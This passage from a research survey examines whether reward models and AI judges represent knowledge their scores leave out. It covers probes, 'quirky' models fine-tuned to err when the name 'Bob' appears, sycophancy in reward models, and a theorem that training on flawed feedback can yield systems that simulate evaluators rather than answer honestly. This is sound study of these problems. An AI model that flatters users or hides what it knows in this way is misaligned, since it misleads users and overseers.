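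In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a stricter check for memorised facts. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. Each word keeps the same tag throughout, so a probe that memorises the tags in training can reproduce them on test sentences. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe could have got most of its accuracy by memorising each word's tag.

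In the drug example, a researcher could label each drug "dangerous" or "safe" at random and test whether the probe predicts these labels in new answers about the same drugs. If it does, its success with the real labels may also come from memorising drug names.

Low selectivity doesn't show that the network lacks the information. It leaves open whether the probe relied on spurious features, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to choosing probes by selectivity, because selectivity penalises memorisation for no good reason and favours simple probes that may miss what a network encodes. That objection is fair if the aim is to find everything a network encodes, but weaker when the question is whether the evaluator or the probe supplied a fact. *Probing via Prompting*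 (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. Its method reached 74.5% on random tags, although its other tests suggested that the method itself contributed little, so the network's representations may have helped.

Another check is to train a classifier on the same labels but give it only the text. If the probe learned everything it needed from the labels, this classifier should do about as well. *Structured but Silent* (2026) made this comparison for probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had a joint accuracy of 60.5%, compared with 36% to 39% for three kinds of text classifier. The activations therefore contributed something that the labels and those text features did not. This doesn't rule out that the probe learned its values from the labels, because it can get facts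 from the activations and learn from the labels how to weigh them.

Testing on unfamiliar items has the same limitation. A probe that has merely memorised drug names will fail on new drugs, but one that has learned to weigh harm heavily will apply that weight to them too. To rule out both memorisation and learned weighting, a researcher needs factual labels and test items that don't overlap with the training items. Gekhman and colleagues met both conditions in their study of hidden knowledge, but they studied models that answer questions. Applying their design to a reward model would also require checking that the score doesn't respond to the fact, for example by comparing the scores of two answers that differ only in whether the drug is dangerous.

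Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes didn't fully meet either condition. They were trained on preference labels, and the two researchers describe them as specific to the kind of data used in training. A probe trained on other judges' activations raised a new judge's agreement with human labels by 0.08 on LLMBar, while one trained on that judge's own activations raised it by nearly 0.3. On JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, the probe trained on other judges lowered agreement slightly. Judges may encode the same information in different ways, so poor transfer doesn't prove that the recovered knowledge came from the labels.

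Training on the labels can raise scores a lot. In another comparison with equal numbers of labels, the judges' verdicts scored 0.550, probes scored 0.634, and judges fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, scored 0.724. The fine-tuned judges may have learned to use what they already represented, or they may have learned the raters' standard from the labels.

### Models with planted knowledge

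These checks would be easier to interpret if researchers knew in advance what a model knows. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by fine-tuning them to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appeared.

Bob's mistakes follow a plausible rule. In the addition task, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For 23 + 45, the model should call only the correct answer, 68, true for Alice and only 78 true for Bob. In another task, Bob decides whether one sentence contradicts another by looking for words such as "not" and "never". The researchers fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 tasks separately, producing 96 models.

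The researchers trained linear probes only on prompts with Alice, where the labels match both the truth and the model's output, so a probe could learn to predict either one. They then applied the probes to prompts with Bob, where the truth and the output differ. A probe that had learned to predict the output would repeat Bob's mistakes.

Probes on the middle layers mostly kept predicting the truth. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of prompts that end in opposite answers, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probe on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones. Its AUROC was 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from the 0.53 of a probe trained on Bob's own labels to the 0.87 of one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. Its training data included no labels from prompts with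 Bob, so it couldn't have learned from labels how to correct Bob's mistakes.

The labels still determined which answer the probe found. Probes trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts and then applied to Alice's prompts didn't follow the model's output either. The output there was correct, so the probes seem to have detected Bob's answer even though the model wasn't giving it. The activations can apparently encode a correct and a mistaken answer together. A probe trained on an evaluator's activations may therefore find the truth or the mistake, depending on its labels, and neither result shows which answer is the evaluator's own.

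Probes on later layers sometimes predicted the model's output instead of the truth, so the researchers used the earliest layer whose performance on the training distribution came close to the best. Unsupervised probes rarely predicted the output, but they were less accurate, recovering 54% of the gap in the harder test. Training them on all the data, including Bob's, reduced the recovery to between 15% and 36%. In the one model tested with more varied prompts, the average recovery over all methods fell from 63% of the gap to 41%.

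One reason the design favours probes is that each model was trained to answer the same kind of question correctly for Alice, and learned to switch between correct and incorrect answers based on a single word. A reward model trained on labels from misinformed raters may never have had a context in which following the truth gave it a lower loss. Its activations might encode the truth less clearly, or only as part of a prediction of what raters believe. The experiments also used questions with two possible answers and models that are small by current standards, none of which was an evaluator.

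Later work on detecting truth in activations has had mixed results. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, cite several studies in which the signal didn't carry over cleanly to other datasets, tasks or models, or to logical changes such as negation. They also explain one way negation can break a probe.

### Separating a judgment from its expression

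Jang and colleagues at KAIST asked language models to judge whether an answer was correct, whether one statement followed from another (entailment), and whether a response was safe. They kept the material the same but varied the instructions. For example, a model might have to say "Yes" if the answer was correct, say "No" if it was correct, or answer the negated question, "Is the proposed answer incorrect?"

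A probe trained on the ordinary question can fail on the negated one because it has partly learned to detect that the model is about to say "Yes". To find the directions responsible, the researchers recorded the model's activations for the same material under two instructions and subtracted one set from the other. They repeated this for many items and pairs of instructions, centred the differences, and found the few directions along which they varied most. The researchers call the space spanned by these directions the *expression subspace*, and it typically had eight dimensions. Finding it doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

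Let w be the probe's weights and let the columns of E be the directions of the expression subspace, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The part of w that lies in the subspace is EEᵀw. Subtracting it gives the weights for what the paper calls the *isolated judgment*:

(I − EEᵀ)w

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves w unchanged.

Suppose the activations contain only two numbers. The first tracks whether the answer is correct, and the second tracks whether the model is about to say "Yes". Under the ordinary question, the activations are (1, 1) for a correct answer and (−1, −1) for an incorrect one. Under the negated question, the second number changes sign, so they become (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A probe with weights (3, 4) scores the correct answer 7 and the incorrect one −7 under the ordinary question, but −1 and 1 under the negated question, which reverses the ranking.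 Each answer's activations differ between the two questions only in the second number, so E is (0, 1) and the formula changes the weights to (3, 0). The correct answer then scores 3 and the incorrect one −3 under both questions.

The real results followed this pattern. The table gives AUROC averaged over the main models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Judgment | Ordinary question: verdict / probe | Negated question: verdict / probe / isolated judgment |
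|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.788 / 0.815 | 0.665 / 0.650 / 0.802 |
| Entailment | 0.864 / 0.866 | 0.627 / 0.504 / 0.827 |
| Safety | 0.894 / 0.903 | 0.782 / 0.480 / 0.891 |

For each task, the researchers estimated the subspace from the effect of negation on the other tasks, without using that task's own negated question. Removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference, and removing the directions along which activations vary most overall made the correctness probe worse.

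Benchmark labels can't explain the rise from 0.650 to 0.802, because the probe learned from the same labels before and after the subtraction. The 0.802 itself does depend on them, since the probe needs labels to find w. The safety labels are human judgments that mix facts with values, so part of the 0.891 may reflect the labellers' standard.

With the ordinary question, the probes beat the verdicts by 0.027 for correctness and by less than 0.01 for the other two judgments, so these models showed little unused knowledge when the question was easy to answer. The large gaps appeared when the instruction made the model's judgment harder to express.

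Another test used no benchmark labels. The researchers trained the probe to predict the model's own verdicts under the ordinary question, then applied it to activations from the negated question. Removing the expression subspace raised the probe's median AUROC for predicting the ordinary verdicts from 0.354 to 0.925. On items where the model's two verdicts contradicted each other, the isolated judgment still predicted the ordinary verdict with an AUROC of 0.953. This is good evidence that the model still represented its earlier judgment, since no outside labels could have supplied it. But a probe trained only on the model's verdicts can't show that the model knows more than those verdicts express.

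To test whether the probe's direction influences the model's verdict, the researchers added it to the activations three-quarters of the way through the network. For each unit added, the model's preference for the reply meaning "correct" rose by 2.39 logits (the raw values that become probabilities) when the choices were Yes and No, by 1.30 when A meant correct, and by 0.46 when B did. Directions from shuffled labels changed it by at most 0.005. Between the largest subtraction and the largest addition, the share of "correct" verdicts rose by 9.3, 4.3 and 2.7 percentage points, respectively. The direction therefore influences the verdict, but the researchers steered with the original probe, not the isolated judgment. The smaller effect when the letters were swapped suggests that the expression component contributed to the result.

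### What this implies for a numerical reward

A reward model with a numerical head outputs a score. It doesn't choose between "Yes" and "No" or answer negated questions, so the failure that Jang and colleagues repaired may not occur in reward models. Their results also don't show that a reward model contains a judgment separate from its score.

Their method could be adapted, however, by giving a reward model the same answer in a confident and a hesitant tone, subtracting one set of activations from the other, and removing the resulting directions from the head's weights. But a change of tone might reasonably change how good an answer is, whereas switching from "Yes" to "A" clearly shouldn't change whether it is correct. So someone has to decide which differences the score should ignore. That decision is part of the intended standard u* and can't be read from the activations.

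### Removing biases from reward models

Fein and colleagues did something close to this with five reward models that output numerical scores. To find a direction for verbosity, they took short and long versions of correct answers to maths problems, averaged the final activations for each, and subtracted one average from the other. They scaled the result to length 1, giving a direction p, and removed it from the final state h before the head computed the score. Because the head is linear, this is the same as changing its weights:

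w · (h − (p · h)p) = (w − (w · p)p) · h

The right-hand side is the KAIST formula with a single direction, so any improvement must come from information that the final state already contained but the head combined badly.

This design also answers much of the objection about labels. Both versions of each answer were correct, so the examples conveyed the researchers' judgment that length shouldn't matter but contained no information about what makes an answer wrong. Knowledge of which answer was right had to come from the reward model. The table shows how often each model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one.

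| Reward model | Short correct answers: before / after removal | Long correct answers: before / after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% / 78.9% | 67.5% / 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% / 84.5% | 71.0% / 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% / 81.9% | 56.2% / 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% / 75.3% | 67.7% / 69.8% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% / 45.8% | 83.7% / 46.6% |

The four newer models penalised long answers, and removing the direction restored much of their accuracy. DeBERTa, an older model, rewarded length. Without the direction it did slightly worse than guessing, so its 83.7% accuracy had come from preferring long answers. It had no knowledge of the maths for the method to recover. A language model wrote the longer versions, so the newer models' penalty may partly reflect real faults in the writing.

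The results for uncertainty were similar. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and removing a direction for hedging brought this drop close to zero. The models also became more selective about when they preferred a direct answer to a hedged one. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B had preferred the direct version of a correct answer about 99% of the time, whether or not it could pick out the correct answer among the alternatives. After the removal, it preferred the direct version 65% of the time on questions where it could pick out the correct answer and 34% on the rest. The two versions used to find the direction contained the same answer, so they couldn't have taught the model when to be confident. This is some of the best evidence that a reward model's score can leave out information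 the model represents, although the score already reflected this information when ranking the answers.

Position bias was harder to remove. The researchers listed the options in the prompt and varied the position of the correct one. Removing the position directions cut DeBERTa's variation in accuracy on maths questions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but left Skywork-Llama-8B's unchanged at about 7.6 points.

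Removing a direction can also discard useful information. In one test, the researchers measured how a reward model's preference for statements of high confidence correlated with its ability to identify the correct answer. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B.

These repairs barely changed overall accuracy. On RewardBench 2, the models averaged 70.1% before any change, 69.3% with the length direction removed and 70.1% with the hedging direction removed. When the reward models chose among 64 answers to each maths problem, removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and DeBERTa accounted for nearly all of the gain. The recovered information helps when the bias would otherwise decide the ranking, which seems to happen in only a small share of ordinary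 comparisons.

### Whether truth and agreement are stored apart

The same method did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues selected questions that the reward model answered correctly, then added a user's suggested answer to each. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models preferred it between 24% and 63% of the time. They then found a direction that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing, and removed it.

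If the network stored agreement along one direction and truth along others, removing the agreement direction should have stopped the models from giving in to wrong suggestions. It often made them give in less, but usually only slightly. Skywork-Qwen-8B gave in on 21.9% of MMLU questions before the removal and 19.4% after. On maths questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B's rate rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

Fein and colleagues also point to a loss of helpful agreement. On maths questions that AllenAI-Llama-8B got wrong by itself, it followed the user's correct suggestion 96.3% of the time before the removal and 27.6% after. They conclude that agreement lies along the same directions as useful signals. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that doesn't know the answer can benefit from the user's suggestion only by deferring to it. Removing deference would therefore remove this benefit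 even if truth and agreement were perfectly separate. The continued agreement with wrong suggestions is better evidence against a simple separation.

In a further test, linear classifiers trained on the final activations to tell harmful agreement from helpful agreement had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.77 across the five models, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for telling long answers from short ones. Separating the two kinds of agreement requires detecting whether the user is right. The final activations therefore seem to encode truth only weakly once a user has given an opinion, at least in a form a linear classifier can read.

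Experiments on chat models suggest a possible reason. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a wrong opinion to multiple-choice questions, and seven models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. They used the logit lens to see which answer each layer of Llama 3.1 8B favoured. A preference for the correct answer grew from about layer 16 when the question included no opinion, but never became strong when the wrong opinion was added. This suggests that the opinion prevents the model from settling on the right answer, and that later layers may have no finished judgment to override.

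However, the logit lens can miss information that a trained probe finds. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, Mukherjee and Sitaram's untrained lens gave the wrong answer at every depth, while trained probes on the same judges did much better. Fein and colleagues examined only the final layer, and Mallen and colleagues found that probes there are more likely to copy the output. In the KAIST study, too, the probe for correctness scored about 0.78 under both the ordinary and negated questions halfway through the network, and the two scores diverged only in later layers.

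The existing results are therefore evidence against a single direction separating truth from agreement at the end of a reward model, but they don't show whether one does so in the middle layers. Mallen and colleagues' design would test this directly. A researcher could train a probe for correctness on a reward model's middle layers, using only prompts without a user's opinion, and then apply it to prompts in which the user states a wrong answer. If the probe still identified the correct answer while the reward model scored the user's answer higher, the reward model would represent the truth separately from its tendency to agree.

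## Getting an evaluator to use what it knows

The easiest way to get an evaluator to use more of its knowledge is to ask it to in the prompt. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* on a reward model that outputs a number, the one Anthropic used to train its assistant Claude 2.

The researchers first measured how the reward model behaved without any special request. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment, and the reward model scored three replies. One only corrected the user, one also explained the correction, and one agreed with the user persuasively. To find a persuasive sycophantic reply, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that another reward model scored highest.

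The Claude 2 reward model scored the sycophantic reply higher than the correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

Neither figure measures unused knowledge directly. A bare correction is less helpful than a full reply, so the 95% partly reflects a reasonable preference for explanations. The researchers ranked misconceptions as harder if Claude 2 rated them more likely to be true, and the reward model may have lacked the same facts as Claude 2.

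The researchers then put a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. They used the reward model with and without this exchange to choose among 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model without the exchange still chose a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An ideal evaluator that always prefers the truth would have chosen one about 25% of the time, presumably because some sets of candidates contained no truthful reply. Averaged over all the misconceptions, adding the exchange made the chosen replies somewhat more truthful, but by much less than using the ideal evaluator did.

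Sharma and colleagues found an effect in the same direction when a reward model chose among 32 candidate replies from an ordinary assistant. They tested feedback, factual questions and poems that the user had attributed to the wrong poet. The unprompted reward model consistently selected more sycophantic replies than the prompted one. But on the questions and the poems, even the unprompted model reduced sycophancy compared with no selection, so it didn't favour sycophancy in every test.

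### What an improvement with the same weights shows

The added exchange contains no facts about sound or poetry, and the reward model's weights stay the same, so if the prompted scores separate true replies from false ones better, the information must already have been in the network. This is more direct evidence than a probe's success, because the reward model's own output layer turned the information into a score, without a new classifier trained on labels.

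But the scores could improve even if the reward model has no relevant knowledge. The user is always wrong in the tests on misconceptions and poems, so the model could do better just by marking down any reply that agrees with the user. The request used for the poems encourages this by asking the assistant to ignore the user's mistakes. Adding users who say true things would show whether the prompted model can tell them apart from users who are wrong.

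The prompt may also change the values the evaluator applies. Suppose an evaluator gives 2 points for agreeing with the user, takes off 1 point for a false claim, and estimates a 0.8 chance that the user's claim is false. A reply that agrees scores 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, and a correction scores 0. If the prompt raises the penalty for falsehood to 5, agreement scores 2 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, so the correction scores higher. The evaluator used its 0.8 estimate in both cases, and only the penalty changed.

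Suppose another evaluator has a penalty of 5 from the start. Its activations encode a 0.8 chance of falsehood, but it scores as if the chance were 0.1, so it gives agreement a score of 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. If the prompt makes it use the 0.8, the score for agreement also falls to 2 − 0.8 × 5 = −2. The prompt has the same effect on the ranking in both cases, but only this evaluator had unused knowledge.

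Unprompted scores on other claims can help separate the two explanations. For a claim with only a 0.1 chance of being false, the first evaluator would give agreement a score of 1.9, compared with 1.2 for the doubtful claim. The second would give 1.5 both times. Real evaluators may use a belief only partially, which looks much like giving it a low weight, so researchers could also apply the same prompt to pairs of replies that differ only in bluntness, where no fact is in question. If the prompt changes those scores too, it has changed more than how the evaluator uses its knowledge.

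A change in values isn't necessarily a fault. A user who asks for the truth has said what they want from an answer, and a reward model that predicts preferences should take this into account. If developers want to apply the same standard when users don't ask, they have to add the request themselves or train the reward model differently.

Retraining on cleaner labels may not be enough to remove a reward model's bias toward agreement. Sharma and colleagues described 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf using 23 features and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose, although truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a weaker pattern in three datasets, including hh-rlhf.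 Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), sycophancy in language models arises mainly in pretraining and in fine-tuning on example answers, before any training on preferences. A reward model could therefore inherit some of its bias toward agreement from its base model.

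### Reasoning before scoring

An evaluator can also write out its reasoning before scoring an answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that conventional reward models tend to learn surface correlations partly because they can't reason about an answer before scoring it. To test whether reasoning helps, researchers have to compare evaluators trained on the same data.

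*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares two versions of a judge, both started from the same language models and trained on the same preference pairs. One version wrote a chain of reasoning before its verdict, while the other gave its verdict immediately. During training, the reasoning judge received +1 for choosing the right answer and −1 otherwise, with no examples of good reasoning to learn from.

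Feng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, compared a conventional reward model with one that reasons. Their reasoning model writes its thoughts about a single answer and then faces a question such as "Is this response good?" The score p is the probability it gives to "Yes". The probability that answer A beats answer B is then

p_A / (p_A + p_B)

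which is the Bradley-Terry formula with p as the strength of each answer. Each p is an average over several samples of reasoning, because the preference labels don't indicate which thoughts were good.

Suppose the model writes two sets of thoughts about the preferred answer, leading to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and two about the rejected answer, leading to 0.5 and 0.3. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so the model gives the preferred answer a 60% chance of winning. Training makes the thoughts about the preferred answer more likely and gives the first set three-quarters of the credit, because 0.9 is three-quarters of 1.2. It also scales the whole update by 0.4, the probability the model gave to the wrong choice, so pairs the model already ranks correctly have less influence.

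The table separates items with checkable answers from items that depend more on taste. The checkable items are maths and code for the judges, and maths alone for the reward model. The other items come from PandaLM, where people compared answers partly on clarity and formality, and from hh-rlhf.

| Evaluator | Checkable items: without / with reasoning | Preference items: without / with reasoning |
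|---|---|---|
| Judge, 7 billion parameters | 79.5% / 90.0% | 70.3% / 72.9% |
| Judge, 32 billion parameters | 90.9% / 98.3% | 76.7% / 78.8% |
| Reward model, 3 billion parameters | 77.2% / 81.6% | 69.2% / 70.5% |

Reasoning added 4.4 to 10.5 points on the checkable items but only 1.3 to 2.6 points on the others. The 1.3-point gain comes from a test set of 1,000 pairs, so it could easily be chance. Noisy labels may also hide some of the benefit. Sharma and colleagues mention that a 52-billion-parameter reward model reached only about 72% on hh-rlhf data, which leaves little room for improvement above 70%.

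Reasoning sometimes made the judges less accurate. The smaller judge's accuracy on safety questions fell from 85.5% to 80.7%, and the larger judge's accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 85.1% to 81.1%. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) describes cases in which a judge's reasoning brought in irrelevant considerations and led it to a worse verdict.

The training method also matters. When Feng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to reason with a standard reinforcement learning method, it scored 64.7% on hh-rlhf and 53.7% on maths, compared with 70.4% and 85.4% for their own method. The standard method also did substantially worse than the conventional reward model, which doesn't reason. They also tested a reasoning judge that Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had reported in *RM-R1* to be better than much larger models, and it scored 62.7% on hh-rlhf and 55.0% on maths. Removing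 the scaling by the probability of the wrong choice from Feng and colleagues' method cut the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on maths from 81.6% to 62.1%.

There is less evidence that reasoning helps with judging creative writing. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 language models acting as judges agreed with people's preferences 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 58.2% for reward models. The judges' reasoning ability had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.08), but the judges also differed in training, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. One judge, OpenAI's o3, scored 72.0% on poetry and 21.7% on scripts. Its score on scripts is far enough below chance to suggest a difference in taste, which more thought about the facts would not correct.

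### Whether reasoning retrieves or computes

If an evaluator gives better verdicts after reasoning, it can reach the right answer, but it may not have represented that answer beforehand. Suppose a judge reads answer A and writes that the drug raises blood pressure, that high blood pressure is dangerous with this heart condition, and that the drug is therefore dangerous for this user. Its weights may have contained both medical facts, but its activations may not have encoded the conclusion until it wrote those facts down. In that case, the judge reached a new conclusion from facts it already knew but hadn't used.

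*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports the closest comparison to the experiment with the truthfulness prompt. It tested three small Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights and the content of the prompts the same, and the models judged more accurately when they reasoned. Like the prompting result, this shows that the existing weights were sufficient for a better verdict. But a long chain of reasoning gives the network many more steps of computation than a short request for the truth does.

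Several results suggest that computation explains much of the gain from reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* reports that reasoning helps judges in maths and coding, where they have to check intermediate steps, but that judges with and without reasoning usually agree on factual recall. If reasoning mainly retrieved stored facts, we would expect it to help with recall, unless the direct verdicts already used those facts. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, accuracy also rose steadily as the researchers allowed longer reasoning. This fits computation better than retrieval, because a proof takes longer to check the more steps it has, while recalling one fact about a drug should take only a sentence.

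Evaluators may also need to learn how to reason usefully. Feng and colleagues had the 3-billion-parameter model write thoughts before any training, then trained a conventional reward model on the answers and those thoughts. Its accuracy on maths was 78.1%, barely above the 77.2% without the thoughts. Training the model to write better thoughts raised accuracy to 81.6%. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports failing to train a reasoning evaluator from an ordinary chat model and succeeding with one that already reasoned before answering. Feng and colleagues, however, succeeded with ordinary chat models, so starting with a reasoning model isn't strictly necessary.

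A probe could help settle whether the evaluator already represents the answer before it reasons. Researchers could train the probe on factual labels, using the activations just before the reasoning starts, and test it on unfamiliar items. If the probe was as accurate as the evaluator's verdict after reasoning, the evaluator already represented the answer. If the probe's accuracy rose only at later points in the chain, the reasoning probably produced the answer, or at least put it in a form that a probe can read.

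A judge's verdict may not follow from its written reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found that a judge rewarded only for the quality of its reasoning could give verdicts that contradicted it. To prevent this, the paper multiplies a reward for the reasoning by a reward for the verdict, so the judge gets nothing if either reward is zero. Reasoning supplied with an answer can also mislead a judge. In one test in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), adding a reasoning chain to the input raised the share of answers that Qwen3-8B accepted from 63.8% to 93.6%, while its agreement with the truth fell from 54.6% to 41.2%.

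### Two systems that fit the same labels

Instead of prompting an evaluator, developers could train it to report what it represents. For example, they could add a second output to a reward model that answers "Is this drug safe for this reader?" and train it on cases that doctors have checked. They would hope that this output is also correct in cases the doctors can't judge.

This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Training could produce a direct translator, which reports what the network represents about the drug, or a human simulator, which reports what a doctor would conclude.

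Suppose the training set has 100 questions and the doctors answer all of them correctly. The direct translator and the human simulator both match all 100 labels, so the training data doesn't favour either. They differ only on questions the doctors would get wrong. If the drug is dangerous because of an interaction that no doctor knows about but the network has inferred from its training text, the translator answers "dangerous" and the simulator answers "safe".

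If the doctors make mistakes in the training set, training that minimises error will favour the simulator. Suppose they always overlook the same interaction and so mislabel 5 of the 100 questions. The simulator still matches all 100 labels, while a translator that represents the interaction correctly matches only 95. The same problem arises for an ordinary reward model whose raters share a mistake.

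### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They model the situation as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Y is the truth about the question, such as whether a piece of code is correct, and D is the system's answer. The evaluator forms its best guess, E, and the system earns 1 point in training if D matches E and 0 otherwise.

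An answer is *truthful* if it equals Y, and *honest* if it is the value of Y that the system considers most likely. A football referee who trusts an assistant's mistaken signal gives an honest decision that isn't truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that truthful and honest answers coincide for a system that is capable enough and has enough information to determine Y, so rewarding true answers is a sensible way to aim for honest ones.

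A *distribution* here is a set of circumstances the system might face, such as ordinary code or code with deliberately hidden faults. A system is *robustly capable* on some distributions if it earns the highest possible expected reward on each of them. An *evaluation simulator* always gives the answer that the evaluator would consider correct. The term is a more general name for the human simulator, because the evaluator could also be a program.

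The first of their two main results covers evaluators that make *learnable mistakes* in training, meaning that the system's best guess about the evaluator's judgment sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. Every robustly capable system is then an evaluation simulator, because the honest answer scores lower where the two guesses differ.

The second result, the impossibility theorem, covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof compares two goals:

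- U gives 1 point if D is the best guess about Y.
- Ũ gives 1 point if D equals E.

On the training distributions, the evaluator is always right, so the same answers are best for both honesty and Ũ. A system that perfectly pursues Ũ everywhere therefore scores as well in training as an honest system, and counts as robustly capable there. On a distribution where the evaluator makes mistakes, the system repeats them. If the training method could produce any robustly capable system, it could produce this one.

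According to the abstract, no strategy based on feedback that "depends only on agent behaviour" produces an honest agent with certainty. The formal theorem instead assumes that the training strategy is *indifferent* between robustly capable systems, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them. Using only behaviour as feedback doesn't imply indifference. Two systems can behave identically in training while one has a simpler internal procedure, and the training algorithm may reliably find the simpler one. If that happened to be the direct translator, feedback on behaviour alone would produce an honest system every time, but the developers would still need some reason other than the feedback to be sure of it.

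*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites 2023 experiments in which a strong language model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's mistakes. It avoided more of them when it was first trained on unlabeled text about the task. This suggests that networks sometimes learn the intended concept because it is easier for them than copying the errors. But the strong models still learned some of the errors, and sycophancy may be especially easy to learn because a simple rule, agreeing with the user, explains many labels.

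These experiments also show a limit of the first theorem, which describes systems that earn the highest possible reward. A real network that fits imperfectly may not pick up some of its evaluator's learnable mistakes.

"With certainty" is a strong standard. The theorem gives no probability for the bad outcome, so it is compatible with a method that produces an honest system 99 times in 100. It also does not cover strategies that use more than behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability methods as a source of feedback, for example, and a developer could reward answers that agree with a probe on the network's activations. The result would depend on whether the probe had found the network's own belief, which is difficult to establish with any probe.

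Their model simplifies the problem by assuming that the system and the developers represent the world with the same variables. But a network may not represent anything that corresponds to "safe for this reader", in which case it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

### Telling the model who is evaluating

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* assumes that feedback will be flawed and adds a description of the flaws to the prompt. For example, the prompt might describe one evaluator as easily swayed and another as less so, and the model learns what each one rewards. At deployment, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training. The hope is that the model will use its knowledge to work out what this evaluator would want.

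The researchers tested the method on single-digit addition with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model saw a sum and a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. The prompt stated each evaluator's suggestibility, s, which was between 0.5 and 1.5 in training. If the user's answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing. If the user's answer was right, the model earned the larger of 1 and s points for agreeing and nothing for disagreeing. At deployment, the prompt stated a suggestibility of zero.

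One comparison model received no description of the evaluator, and another received shuffled descriptions that didn't match the rewards. If the values of s were spread evenly over the range, agreeing with a wrong answer earned these models 1 point on average, the same as correcting it, so the rewards gave them little incentive to stop agreeing.

| Model | Agreed with a wrong answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
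| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The first row adds up to 100%, so the original model's errors were all cases of agreeing with a wrong answer. A language model of this size can surely add single digits, so this is a clear example of a model having knowledge it didn't use. Training with correct descriptions got the model to use much of that knowledge, but unreliably. In six of nine runs with different random seeds, the model learned to respond strongly to the description, and in the other three it remained sycophantic. The standard deviation of accuracy was 19.3 points.

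The test was also easier than eliciting latent knowledge. When s was below 1, correcting a wrong answer received a higher reward than agreeing with it, so the training data included many evaluators who rewarded the truth. The deployment prompt only extended a pattern the model had already seen. In the drug example, even the most careful rater may miss the danger. A harder version of the arithmetic test would train only on values of s above 1, where agreeing always receives the higher reward, and then state a suggestibility of zero in the deployment prompt.

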